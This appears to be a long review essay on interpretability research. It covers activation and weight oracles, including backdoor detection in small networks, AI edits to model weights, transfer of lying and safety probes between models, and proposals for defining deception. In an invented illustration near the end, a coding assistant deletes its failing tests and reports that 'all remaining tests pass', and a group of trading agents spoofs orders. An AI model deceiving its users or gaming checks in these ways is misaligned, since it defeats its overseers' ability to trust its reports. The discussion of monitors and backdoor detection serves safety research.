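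The team sees complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several and thinks an additional researcher would probably do more good elsewhere. Nanda is harsher in the talk, saying that all the ambitious work was useless for the Sonnet problem.

The blogger yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, thinks this change of aim combines the worst of two approaches. Researchers still put a lot of extra work into studying a network's internals, but their results now have to compete with those of methods that skip this work. Researchers can score understanding and results separately, but yogesh thinks that in practice the score for results will decide which projects continue, whether or not anybody learned how the model works.

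Google DeepMind reasonably answers that a task can test understanding. For instance, researchers can train a hidden goal into a model and see whether colleagues who don't know the goal can find it. But the history of the Sonnet result partly supports yogesh. The project began when someone at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds measurable tasks helpful for checking a final result but not much help along the way. If the team had simply searched for whatever vector produced the most misbehaviour, it would probably have found one, and the 8% would have meant nothing.

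### AI systems that explain activations

Whichever aim they choose, people have to interpret what they find in a network, and this takes a long time, so several groups have trained language models to do it. If these models were reliable, they would greatly reduce the effort needed to study each new system, and that effort is the main practical complaint against mechanism-based research.

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs to answer questions about activations, make yes-or-no classifications, and use the activations from a stretch of text to predict the words before or after it. More varied training made the oracles better at questions unlike any they had trained on.

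The researchers checked the oracle's answers on models whose secrets they knew. They trained one model to play Taboo, where it had to get the user to guess the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle could identify both the model's goal and the secret word from the activations. On similar auditing tasks, the best oracles did as well as earlier methods that examine a model's internals.

However, a correct answer doesn't prove that the oracle has found a hidden thought. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that activations carry traces of the surrounding text, so an oracle may be able to reconstruct the text and answer from that. If the Taboo player has just given hints about bark and leaves, anyone who read the conversation would guess "tree". The paper recommends using better training conversations and taking activations from several layers and places in the text, but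 predicts that most future progress will come from a better basic training task.

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, don't need questions with known answers. An autoencoder learns to compress its input and then rebuild it. Here the input is a model's activations, and the compressed version is an explanation in English. Rebuilding the activations partly checks the explanation, since one that leaves out too much won't contain enough information to rebuild them. But an explanation could pass this check and still contain false details alongside true ones.

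In a passage that yogesh quotes, Anthropic's researchers warn that the part that writes the explanations might infer more than the activations contain and "describe structure that is not actually present". They also can't tell which part of an activation led to which part of an explanation. Such a tool might, for example, wrongly report that a model was thinking about being in a test. In a case like Sonnet 4.5, researchers would need to check such a report by steering the model and watching what it does.

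### Language models that read weights

All these tools need the network to run on some input. They may therefore miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a secret trigger, if nobody uses the trigger. The weights are always available, so a system that could read them might find the backdoor without the trigger.

Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a language model with 3 billion weights to read tiny transformers with about 2,000. They first asked it to calculate what a small network would output for a given input. When it had to work through a whole block of the network at once, its accuracy stalled at 45%. The researchers then found that the block's input alone was enough to get 45.1%, so the model had learned to ignore most of the weights it was supposed to be reading. When they left the multiplications by weights to the language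 model and used ordinary code for the remaining steps, accuracy on unfamiliar networks rose to 99%.

As a safety test, the researchers trained an oracle to answer questions about ten harmless kinds of fault, then gave it networks with backdoors, which were absent from its training. It scored 0.81 across four types of backdoor, where chance is 0.5. A hand-designed formula scored slightly higher than the oracle on the type of backdoor it suited (0.93 against 0.89), but on a fainter version of that backdoor the formula scored 0.45 and the oracle 0.77.

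The oracle is still far from practical use. In a test with only the easiest type of backdoor, it flagged 94% of the affected networks but also 20% of the clean ones. At those rates, if 10 networks in 1,000 had a backdoor, it would flag about 9 of them along with 198 clean ones. Kabra and colleagues also say that it detects statistical signs that tend to accompany a backdoor, not the backdoor's mechanism.

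In November 2026, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra could read and edit weights without special training. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 5.5, mostly on different networks, fixing the grading rules in advance and trying most tasks several times.

| Task | What the AI could use | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
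|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | Weights only | 4 of 4 games | 3 of 4 games |
| Name the language a text model learned from | Code, middle layers only | 6 of 6 attempts | 5 of 15 attempts |
| Find the copying heads | Code, middle layers only | Exact in all 3 models | Included the right head in 15 of 15 attempts |
| Pick the sycophantic model of a pair | Code, weights only | 0 of 4 attempts | 6 of 6 attempts |
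| The same | Code and attention patterns | 3 of 3 pairs | 6 of 6 attempts |
| Improve a small model's maths score | Code and 50 batches of test runs | 7.9% to 48.1% | 6.7% to 58.1% |

These tasks share the name "weight-space programming", but Astra did them in different ways. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, observes that Astra read raw weights without writing any code in only three of the eight original experiments, all on networks with 17,000 to 172,000 weights. For every real language model, it wrote programs to analyse the weights, as a human engineer would.

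Even the games were easier than they sound. The original networks saw a small grid, and the prompt identified which inputs stood for the player, moving objects and so on. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, mapped the large weights with three lines of code, and the map for Breakout shows a player along the bottom row. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, got three of the four games right with a model running on a laptop. However, *Computation, not weight access* (2026) reports that later re-runs reproduced the result and showed that it depended on having the weights intact, so the answers weren't pure guesswork.

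Kundu made the task harder by using networks that read the 128 unlabeled bytes of an Atari console's memory. Claude identified the bytes with unusually large weights, and for Pong and Breakout it then recalled from published lists which byte holds the ball's position. It recalled nothing that matched the bytes for Ms. Pac-Man and got that game wrong every time.

The same habit explains the language results. One of Kundu's three text models had learned from English, one from Python code and one from Japanese in Roman letters. Claude answered "English" in all 15 attempts, so its five correct answers are no evidence that it could tell the languages apart. It did much better on the copying heads, whose true locations Kundu had measured by running the models on repeated random characters. Claude found them with a method that interpretability researchers published in 2021. But it also expected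 previous-token heads to be in the first layer, so it kept missing the strongest one in the Python model, which was in a later layer.

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) shows how convincing an invented explanation can be. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers, but no tools or class names. One classifier sorted satellite photographs into six kinds of land with 99.57% accuracy. Claude correctly identified a feature for dark green and the output it favoured. That output meant "trees", but Claude called it "frog" because it was 70% confident that the network classified animal photographs from CIFAR-10, a well-known set of test images.

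Ahmed also took a network that had actually learned from CIFAR-10 and renumbered its outputs. Claude still saw which outputs belonged together, so it was reading the weights. But it named them in the usual CIFAR-10 order, and all nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong. Most of these tests ran only once, and nobody could trace 125,000 weights by hand in one reply, so access to code might have helped. Even so, Claude got many of the details right but fitted them to the most familiar case it knew. This is a problem for scaled specificity, which depends on AI noticing what is unusual about a case.

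A correct answer may also come with a doubtful explanation. In Kundu's sycophancy test, one model in each pair had learned to repeat whatever answer the user suggested. Claude picked it out from the weights every time by looking for attention heads that copy answer labels such as "A" or "B". But the heads it named all failed Kundu's preset check, which measured how much more a head attends to the user's suggestion in the sycophantic model than in the other. The heads it named after seeing attention patterns all passed. Nobody has confirmed Claude's explanation, though the failures don't refute it, since a head's role in copying a label may not be visible in its attention pattern. And with only three pairs, random guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

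Repairs can likewise succeed without much understanding of what was wrong. Kundu gave Claude a network that repeatedly failed to drive a virtual car to the top of a hill. Claude correctly diagnosed that the network always pushed right, and Claude's best edit raised the success rate from 0% to 100%. But across this task and a similar one with a lunar lander, nine of Claude's ten edits switched off what the network had learned and replaced it with a textbook solution.

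The most famous repair, to the small language model Qwen3.5-0.8B, has a clearer explanation. On a set of 500 maths problems, 93% of the model's answers ran into the length limit, largely because it got stuck repeating itself. Astra wrote pairs of short texts with and without repetition, and used the difference in activations to find a direction v associated with looping. It then changed two layers. Each layer multiplies a list of activations h₁, h₂, … by columns of weights w₁, w₂, … and adds up the results. From 64 columns in each layer, Astra subtracted a multiple of v, which we can write as cⱼv for column j. The effect is

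new output = old output − (c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ + … + c₆₄h₆₄) × v

with the 64 edited columns numbered from 1. Each column has 1,024 weights, so the edit changed 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model.

The formula looks very similar to the one for Sonnet 4.5. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* that Astra's edit is a form of activation steering whose strength depends on the current activations. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, did the same job with a standard optimisation method that took a couple of minutes and changed an eighth as many weights. Astra's choice of known techniques was sensible, which is impressive enough, but the evidence doesn't suggest that it had a new kind of insight into the weights.

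Maier (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming* that the edit removed an obstacle and added no mathematical ability. Astra barely improved Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops. It made only one attempt at Qwen for each budget of test runs, and with 25 batches instead of 50, the score reached only 14.1%.

When Kundu set Claude the same task, Claude changed the model's final output without altering the looping direction. Claude made the choice of each word more random and adjusted the scores of the word "Wait" and of the marker that ends the model's reasoning. The extra randomness alone brought the maths score to between 20.9% and 22.1%, and the full edit brought it to 58.1%. Since this different edit also worked, the success of Astra's edit isn't enough to show that the direction it removed caused the loops.

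## Do findings about one AI system hold for the next?

When Claude looked for attention heads in Kundu's three text models, knowledge from older models was only partly reliable. Farr and colleagues think mechanism-based safety work needs such knowledge to be much more reliable. They call the two assumptions behind this work fixity of structure (the structures researchers find will last as AI becomes more capable) and reliability of extrapolation (researchers can use those structures to predict what a system will do).

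### Networks that compensate for damage

Farr and colleagues rely heavily on an experiment in *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023). It used Chinchilla 7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, and 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. The researchers measured each layer's importance in two ways. First they calculated how much the layer's output adds directly to the score of the model's preferred answer. Then they replaced that output with the layer's output on a different prompt, let the rest of the network run, and measured how far the score fell. For most layers and prompts, the fall in score was smaller than the direct contribution, although it should be at least as large because replacing a layer's output should also disrupt the later layers that use it.

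This happened because later layers compensated. When the researchers removed one attention layer, a later attention layer often added more to the same answer's score. Some of the simpler layers near the end, which normally lower the leading answer's score, also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score. If one of these layers adds 2 points to the score of "baseball", removing it lowers the score by only 2 − 0.7 × 2 = 0.6 points, so anyone who judges the layer by this experiment will think it less than a third as important as it is in the undamaged model.

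This is a problem for safety work. If a team disables the part of a network it suspects of producing lies and sees little change, it can't conclude that the part had no role. It also can't count on removing the part that normally produces a behaviour to eliminate that behaviour.

It is less clear whether networks keep spare pathways in reserve, as the 70% figure might suggest. At layer 23 of Chinchilla's 32, nearly all the compensation came from late layers suppressing the answer less, rather than from a second component taking over the work. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) identifies another, almost trivial source of repair. Before a network produces its output, it divides its activations by their overall size. Removing a component can reduce that size, which gives everything that remains more weight. In the small model Pythia-160M, removing a head from the last attention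 layer led to some repair even though no later component could compensate for the loss.

The Chinchilla experiment also isn't evidence for or against the first assumption, since it concerned one model that stayed the same throughout. McGrath and colleagues point out that other researchers had seen similar backup behaviour in GPT-2 small, and suggest that it may be universal. If so, self-repair is a finding about mechanisms that carries over from one model to another.

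### Thousands of explanations for one network

Even when an experiment on a network works as intended, its result may fit many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to compute XOR, a function of two inputs that gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A network can do this in several ways. It can check that at least one input is 1 and then rule out the case where both are, or it can check separately for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so the researchers could search it exhaustively for the method it used.

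The researchers found 85 parts of the network that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest. On average, each part could be consistently interpreted as a series of logical steps in about 536 ways, which makes more than 45,000 explanations in all. The researchers also chose two methods of computing XOR in advance and searched the network for places that matched them under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each method.

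The problem was worse in bigger networks. The median number of explanations from the first kind of search rose from 38 with two units in each hidden layer to 910,000 with five. The number fell when a network had to learn several functions at once, but only up to about four functions. That is mildly encouraging for language models, which have a great deal to learn, but nobody can search one exhaustively. In a network somewhat larger than the five-unit ones, trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

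Méloux and colleagues accept that this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict and control the network, because any of the explanations will do. It matters more for transfer, because two explanations that fit one network equally well can lead to different predictions about the next one, or about the same network after more training, and researchers can't tell from the first network's evidence which to trust. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes comparing whole families of circuits instead of single ones, and treating two explanations as equivalent when the same circuits could implement both. This defines "the same mechanism" but doesn't show which mechanism a large model has.

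### Probes that work on other models

Quite a lot carries over between models that different companies have trained separately, provided that researchers first translate between the models. This may be surprising given the results on self-repair and XOR, and given that a model's internal representations can change while its behaviour stays the same.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, first confirmed that translation is necessary. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same number of layers and the same number of activations in each, so a probe from one will run on the other without any adjustment. It did no better than chance. The researchers then chose a few hundred example texts, called anchors, and described every new text x by the angles between its activations and those of the anchors a₁ to aₖ:

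r(x) = [θ(x, a₁), θ(x, a₂), …, θ(x, aₖ)], where θ(u, v) = arccos(u·v / (|u||v|))

For example, suppose model A represents a text as (1, 0) and an anchor as (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. Model B has the same arrangement rotated by 90 degrees, so it represents them as (0, 1) and (−1, 1). A probe that reads the first coordinate will fail on B, but the angle between the text and the anchor is still 45 degrees. The list of angles also has the same length for every model, however many activations it has.

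Bakker and Louizos trained probes on these angles in one model and used them unchanged on other models. Each score below is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

| What the probe predicts | Model it runs on | Probe trained on that model | Probe from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer to an exam question | Llama with 70 billion weights (other probe from one with 1 billion) | 0.960 | 0.948 |
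| The right answer to a question that invites a common mistake | Average of six models | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Whether the model's reply is unsafe | Average of six models | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Whether a maths solution will turn out correct | Average of four models | 0.818 | 0.780 |
| The same | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.785 | 0.524 |

The first row means that a team could develop a probe on a small model and use it on one 70 times as large. Transfer from the large model to the small one didn't work, but even a probe trained on the small model scored only 0.682 on it. Transfer was generally worse when the receiving model was bad at the task. In the second row, much of the loss came from a single Llama model that answered few of the questions correctly.

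The last row is the most worrying. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B found a signal for whether the model's solution would be correct, but probes from other models missed it completely. On exam questions, probes from the same pool of models as the safety probes worked very well on GPT-OSS, with an average score of 0.944. So probes from other models can work on a model for one subject and fail on it for another.

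Researchers can also fit a direct translation between two models. If h_A and h_B are their activations on the same text, the simplest translation is

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

where M is a table of coefficients and b a list of constants. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains why probes and steering vectors have to travel by different routes. A steering vector v is a change that someone adds to A's activations, so on B it becomes Mv, and b cancels out. A probe with coefficients w expects to read A's activations, so someone has to translate B's activations back into A's with a second table N. On B, its coefficients become Nᵀw, where Nᵀ is N with rows and columns swapped. N isn't simply M in reverse, because the two models may have different numbers of activations. When the moved vector works, this shows that it does the same job in B, but not that the two models represent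 the matter identically.

### Shared features and facts

When sparse autoencoders find different features in two models, the mismatch may come from the tool rather than the models. Two autoencoders trained on the same model and data often learn different features even if only their random starting points differ. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, tested this by training one set of features for four language models from different families, each with about 1 billion weights. The shared features reproduced 96.6% as much of the variation in the models' activations as separate sets did.

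The models may have shared features only because the training rewarded them for it. The researchers therefore froze the features and attached new models, training only the parts that translate into and out of the shared set. Qwen3.5-2B, three-quarters of whose blocks use a different form of attention, reached 97% of what a dedicated set would achieve. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports a similar result. When two of its models processed the same text, each with 32 active features, they typically shared about 24 of them. The overlap was just as high for a model that had not been used to learn the features.

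Labels carried over well too. In one check by Ognev and colleagues, a single description fitted all four models for 88 of 90 features. The models differ more in how they use the features. Two measures of a feature's role had average correlations of only 0.52 and 0.48 between models. Someone who finds a feature for "threats" in a new model can therefore be fairly confident about what activates it, but much less confident about what suppressing it will do.

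Models trained on different languages can represent facts in similar ways. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026), researchers took activations that carried a fact, such as a country's capital, from an English-only model. They used a single rotation to map these activations into models trained only on French, German, Spanish, Japanese or Chinese. This moved the answer in the intended direction 66% to 85% of the time, compared with 76% to 98% when the activations came from the receiving model itself. The English-German rotation also worked for six other kinds of fact without refitting.

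But *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) found that a simple translation between unrelated models worked only at the very top of the network. Moving the translation back by one block barely affected transfer from Qwen to Llama, but from Llama to Qwen it cut the score on 100 exam questions from 58 to 0. This test was more demanding because the second model had to write whole answers from the translated activations. It may be possible to translate one fact or one yes-or-no judgement at a depth where nobody can translate everything the model is doing.

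### The extrapolator's circle

All these researchers could check whether transfer had worked because they had the right answers for the second model, which a safety team often lacks. Suppose a probe for lying works on model A, and a developer wants to use it on a new model B. Without examples of honest and dishonest answers from B, the developer has no evidence that the probe works there. They could collect some and see whether the probe can tell them apart, but with enough examples they could train a new probe on B and wouldn't need the old one.

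Researchers study a substitute because they can't learn enough from the target directly, but to know that the substitute is a good guide, they seem to need the knowledge of the target that they lack. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle. His book *Across the Boundaries* (2008) is mainly about biology and social science, but Trott argues in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that research on language models has the same problem.

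Steel's answer is comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the substitute, then compare it with the target only at the stages where a difference is likely and would affect the outcome. For example, aflatoxins, which are poisons from mould, cause cancer in rats, but experiments on mice had not found this effect. Testing the poisons on people would be unethical, but researchers could compare how the three species process them. The first stage is similar in all three. In the second, mice neutralise the poisons very effectively, while rats and humans do not, so rats are the better guide to the effect in humans.

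Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, reply that this doesn't escape the circle. The comparison needed studies of human metabolism, and they argue that once those exist, the rat experiments are redundant. That seems too strong, because the human studies showed what happens to the poison in human cells but didn't follow anyone until they developed a tumour. The rat experiments provided that part of the chain.

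Howick and colleagues have a better objection: a cause may act by a route nobody knows about. Doctors once expected certain heart drugs to save lives after a heart attack because the drugs suppress extra heartbeats, which researchers had linked to sudden death. In a trial, 4.5% of patients taking either of two of these drugs died of arrhythmia or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% on a placebo. Howick and colleagues think knowledge of mechanisms is often most useful as a warning. The arthritis drug benoxaprofen did well in trials on people up to 65 but killed some older patients. Doctors had reason to be suspicious because the liver breaks down the drug, and it works less well in frail old people. Francesco Guala (2010), in *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing*, considers Steel's account the best so far but thinks people may sometimes extrapolate successfully without tracing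 a process.

Applied to the lying probe, Steel's method would have roughly three steps. First, the developer runs the anchor texts through both models and checks whether they form a similar pattern, which requires no labels. Next, the developer moves some probes for things that are easy to label, such as correct exam answers. Finally, they use their few labelled examples of lying to test the step most likely to differ, by checking whether B's activations separate lies from honest answers in the same way as A's. They can't skip this last check, because with GPT-OSS the exam results would have given them good reason to trust a maths probe that was no better than guessing.

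Checking a probe takes far fewer labels than training one, so the last step doesn't immediately bring back the circularity. Bakker and Louizos trained theirs on 2,000 solutions. With 50 correct and 50 incorrect maths solutions, a useless probe would score above 0.62 only about 2% of the time, while a probe as good as the one trained on GPT-OSS would almost always do so. The same reasoning applies to fixes that AI agents find on small models and developers want to use on large ones.

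However, lies have no answer key to check against, as maths solutions do. A developer can tell a model to lie and record what happens, but lying on instruction may look different inside the network from lying to protect a goal. Even within one model, probes can fail badly on a type of deception missing from their training data. The developer may not have even 50 trustworthy examples of the lies that matter most.

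### New architectures and scaffolds

Ordinary engineering can make a finding obsolete even when no AI system is trying to evade its monitors. Farr and colleagues give the example of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. Mamba reads text in order and keeps updating a running summary, so it has no explicit attention pattern for researchers to examine. In 2024, Ali and colleagues proved that Mamba's calculation is equivalent to a hidden form of attention, but they still had to alter the tools others had built for transformers so that the tools could use this hidden attention.

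This case supports Farr and colleagues on the effort that transfer requires, since the adaptation took expert work. It gives less support to the idea that a new architecture makes old knowledge useless, because researchers could reuse the tools once somebody had found a description that covered both architectures. Other evidence is similarly mixed. The shared features carried over to Qwen3.5-2B despite its unusual attention. The maths probe failed on GPT-OSS, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Bakker and Louizos suspect that this design contributed to the failure but can't separate its effect from that of other differences, and the probes for exam questions worked despite the same architecture.

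A scaffold changes a network's input but not the network itself. None of these studies tested probes inside a scaffold, but some of the results suggest that new text can lower a probe's score as much as a new model can. When Bakker and Louizos moved their maths probe to other models, its score fell from 0.818 to 0.780. When they kept the model and switched from competition problems to school problems, it fell to 0.753, though correctness may be harder to predict on the second set. A probe for unsafe replies scored as low as 0.651 when both the model and the source of the prompts changed.

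A scaffold can also move part of a calculation out of the network, as with the planning probe and the external notes. Translating activations doesn't help then, because the relevant information is no longer in them. The developer also has to monitor the notes and know how this particular scaffold uses them.

### A limit or a cost?

Farr and colleagues think that failed transfer has a deeper cause, which they call the multiple realizability of neural computations. The term comes from the philosophy of mind and describes anything that different physical arrangements can produce. Money, for example, can take the form of coins, banknotes or entries in a bank's computer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* explains Hilary Putnam's argument that if creatures with different kinds of body can have the same mental state, such as pain, then that state can't be identical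 to any one kind of physical state. Jerry Fodor later extended the argument to sciences such as economics.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two forms of multiple realizability. In the first, systems with different structures produce the same state. In the second, more radical form, a single system produces the same state in different ways at different times. Two language models that represent lying differently would be an example of the first. Self-repair looks like the second, at least when a later attention layer takes over.

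Putnam's conclusion is only about identity. Applied to AI, it implies that lying is not the same thing as any particular pattern of activations, so no list of such patterns can define lying for every future system. Researchers could still explain a given model's lies by its activations, just as someone can explain how a mint makes coins even though some money is paper. Philosophers also disagree about how much the argument proves. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, criticises its use against the view that physics can explain whatever the higher-level sciences explain.

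Cases that look different may also turn out to be alike. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science mentions an early reply to Putnam's argument, that all instances of memory might share some physical property after all, and notes that more recent critics doubt whether multiple realizability is as common as people assumed. In the experiments with anchors, Llama and Mistral seem to have nothing in common when researchers compare raw activations, but much of the difference disappears when they compare angles instead. Rotating the coordinates hardly makes the mechanism different. Still, the moderate correlations between the roles of shared features suggest that some real differences remain.

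Multiple realizability sets a limit in principle on finding a single description of internal parts that will identify lying in any system. For someone who wants to understand or monitor particular models, it adds work, because each new system has to be studied. That work is smaller when researchers can translate what they already know to the new system and need labels only to check the result.

This work could become unmanageable if a model kept changing how it produced a behaviour faster than anyone could check. Self-repair is not yet evidence that this happens, because the layers in Chinchilla compensated for damage that researchers deliberately caused. McGrath and colleagues note that the model would never encounter such damage in normal use.

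## How could research spread an insight without turning it into a general law?

Bakker and Louizos could move a probe from one model to another because the two models arranged a set of example texts in a similar pattern. Sahil designed live theory for insights where nobody knows of such a pattern, or where the part that all cases share contains too little to be useful. Sahil thinks AI will be able to transfer these insights between cases.

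### Sahil's argument

When a reader asked to see the core arguments laid out more clearly, Sahil replied with a list of short claims. Put in order, they make roughly this argument:

1. Until now, people have spread things widely by copying a fixed structure, such as the code of a website.
2. A general theory is a way of spreading an insight to many cases.
3. Theorists do this mainly with formulas that have parameters, quantities that each user sets to suit their own case. Such a formula is a fixed structure that everyone copies.
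4. For a short period, AI will be only mildly creative, but it will become so cheap, fast and reliable that people use it everywhere.
5. AI of this kind can turn informal instructions, such as a comment that describes what a program should do, into formal ones, such as the program itself.
6. So people will be able to spread things without a fixed structure, because AI can create a suitable structure for each case when someone needs it.
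7. This includes theories, so an insight can spread even if the cases have no pattern in common.

The first claim is too strong if taken literally. Doctors pass on a feel for diagnosis through years of supervised practice, and judges apply old decisions to new cases without a formula connecting them. But both methods are slow and need experts, so the claim is reasonable if it is about what people could do without much time or expert help.

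The step from programs to theories is harder to defend. A programmer can run the program the AI wrote and see whether it does what the comment described. A researcher can test a definition of deception on examples, but first has to decide which examples are deceptive. Success with code is therefore fairly weak evidence that AI will do well with concepts like deception.

### Templates and individually written emails

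Farr and colleagues illustrate the difference with a conference invitation. The usual way to write to 500 people is a template that begins "Dear {FirstName}", which a program fills in from a list. The organiser could instead give a language model the purpose of the invitation and some facts about each person, and have it write 500 emails that need not share a single sentence. *Autostructures*, a call for volunteers for a 2026 project led by Kuil Schoneveld and Sahil, adds that the example only serves to build intuition and that such emails wouldn't be good to have.

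The same contrast applies to theories. In live theory, a researcher with an insight writes a theory-prompt, and a practitioner who wants to use the insight describes their case in an application-prompt.

| Step | Conventional theory | Live theory |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the insight | Theorists compare cases and keep what they have in common | Theorists collect examples, hunches, warnings and partial formulas |
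| Sharing it | They publish a formula with variables | They publish a theory-prompt |
| Describing a new case | The practitioner measures a value for each variable | The practitioner writes an application-prompt |
| Combining the two | Anyone can substitute the values, and everyone gets the same result | AI writes a definition or model for this case |
| Relating two results | One turns into the other if the values change | They may have no formula in common |

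Nobody can measure a language model's deceptiveness and put the number into an equation, as an engineer does with a spring's stiffness. *Live Conversational Threads* (Adiga, 2025) describes ordinary theory as generalising by exclusion, because it discards whatever the contexts don't share. A researcher who studies a model's internals and one who designs behavioural tests may want different things from an insight about deception. Adiga would give each a separate formalism, and sees no reasonable candidate for a single definition.

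This rests on a view of the concepts of deception, harm and power, which *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities (MoSSAIC)* compares to what the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein called family resemblances. His best-known example is games. A child throwing a ball at a wall needs physical skill, which chess doesn't, and has no opponent to beat. Each game resembles some others, though perhaps no feature belongs to all of them.

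That may well be true of deception, but resemblance is a loose guide. Almost any two things are alike in some respect, and a long enough chain of similar cases can lead from lying to politeness or camouflage, so someone still has to decide where to stop.

In live theory, definitions stay open, so one insight can produce different definitions in different places. Sahil worried in the opening talk of the series that people would treat live theory as another name for autoformalization, the automatic translation of informal mathematics into a language in which a computer can check each step. In autoformalization, mathematicians usually start with a definition or theorem, and the AI makes it precise enough to check.

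### One idea in several models of inflation

The closest thing to an existing example comes from economics. *Inflation is Conflict* (Lorenzoni and Werning, 2023) argues that the immediate cause of inflation is disagreement over relative prices. Suppose workers want an hour's pay to buy 11 loaves of bread, while bakers want it to buy only 10. At €22 an hour and €2 a loaf, the workers are satisfied, but the bakers raise the price to €2.20 so that an hour's pay buys 10 loaves. The workers then ask for €24.20, which again buys 11. Wages and prices both rise by 10% in each round, but neither side's gain lasts.

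Many things might start or worsen such a conflict, and different economic models describe different causes. Lorenzoni and Werning therefore work out what their idea implies in several models instead of proposing one model to replace the rest. They conclude that inflation deserves "a wider and more adaptable framework" that sits on top of most models. Farr and colleagues would like a similar framework for deception, harm, power-seeking and autonomy, for which researchers have been unable to agree on definitions.

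However, Lorenzoni and Werning compare their framework to growth accounting, which economists use to divide a country's growth into contributions from capital and labour and a remainder:

growth of output = α × growth of capital + (1 − α) × growth of labour + remainder

Here α is capital's share of income. The formula is an ordinary abstraction with a parameter, and it is useful across models because economists can use it whatever they think caused the growth. The inflation example shows that one idea can be useful in several formal models, but it doesn't show that those models lack a common pattern. It also can't show whether AI would build and check such models reliably, because two economists did that work.

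### Separate kinds of belief

Sahil's comments include a small example closer to AI. The philosopher David Chalmers suggests saying that a language model has a "quasi-belief" if people can usefully interpret its behaviour as if it believed something. He accepts that the behaviour is sometimes unstable, but thinks enough of it is consistent for such interpretations to work.

Sahil thinks the word encourages people to extrapolate from this core to situations where it fails. Rationalising resembles being rational in some ways, but calling it "quasi-rationality" would miss what is wrong with it. Sahil suggests a separate label for each context X, an "X-belief", with its own list of what does and doesn't follow. For instance, when a coding assistant "believes" that a file is in a certain folder, an observer might safely predict which folder it will open, but not necessarily whether it will give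 another user the same answer.

This is a sensible precaution, and it would have helped with GPT-OSS-20B, where other models' probes worked for exam questions but not for maths. But researchers found this difference by measuring it, and separate labels would not have helped them predict where the signal would change. If each context gets its own label, a finding in one context gives no reason to expect anything in the next, so researchers have to start again each time unless they know which contexts are alike.

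### Deception by an assistant and on an exchange

None of the group's published examples takes one theory-prompt for deception all the way to finished definitions. The following illustration is invented, including its numbers, but it shows what the proposal asks of AI. The theory-prompt might contain these notes:

- Deceivers give others a false picture and gain from its being false.
- True statements, silence and good timing can all deceive.
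- Honest mistakes don't count.
- A seller who paints over accident damage on a car is deceiving the buyer, but a poker player who bluffs is following the rules of the game.

In the first application-prompt, a developer describes a chat assistant that fixes programs. The developer can read its activations and can ask it the same question under different conditions. The main worry is that it reports success when it has failed. From this, AI might produce a definition that uses two probabilities. Let p be the probability that the assistant itself assigns to a claim, as estimated with a probe, and let q be the probability that a typical user assigns to the claim after reading the reply. The reply is deceptive if

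p ≤ 0.2 and q ≥ 0.8

and if the assistant gives a more accurate reply when misleading the user would gain it nothing. Suppose it deletes the tests that its program failed and then writes, "All remaining tests pass." That is literally true. But if p is 0.1 for the claim that the program works, q is 0.9, and the assistant admits the failure when nothing depends on the answer, the definition correctly counts the reply as deceptive.

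The second application-prompt comes from the operator of a stock exchange where a company runs a group of trading agents. The agents make no statements. The operator can't look inside them but can see every order. Some agents place orders to buy 10,000 shares and cancel nearly all of them before anyone can accept. Other traders see what looks like strong demand and expect a price of €10.40. If they had known how often the group cancels, they would have expected €10.00. Meanwhile, other agents in the group sell 2,000 shares at €10.40, earning €800 more than they would have at €10.00. This is a form of market manipulation called spoofing.

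Here AI might define deception by two comparisons. Let m be the price that outsiders expect and m* the price they would expect if they knew the group's habits. Let G be the group's profit and G* the profit it would have made if outsiders had known. The group is deceptive if

|m − m*| > €0.10 and G > G*

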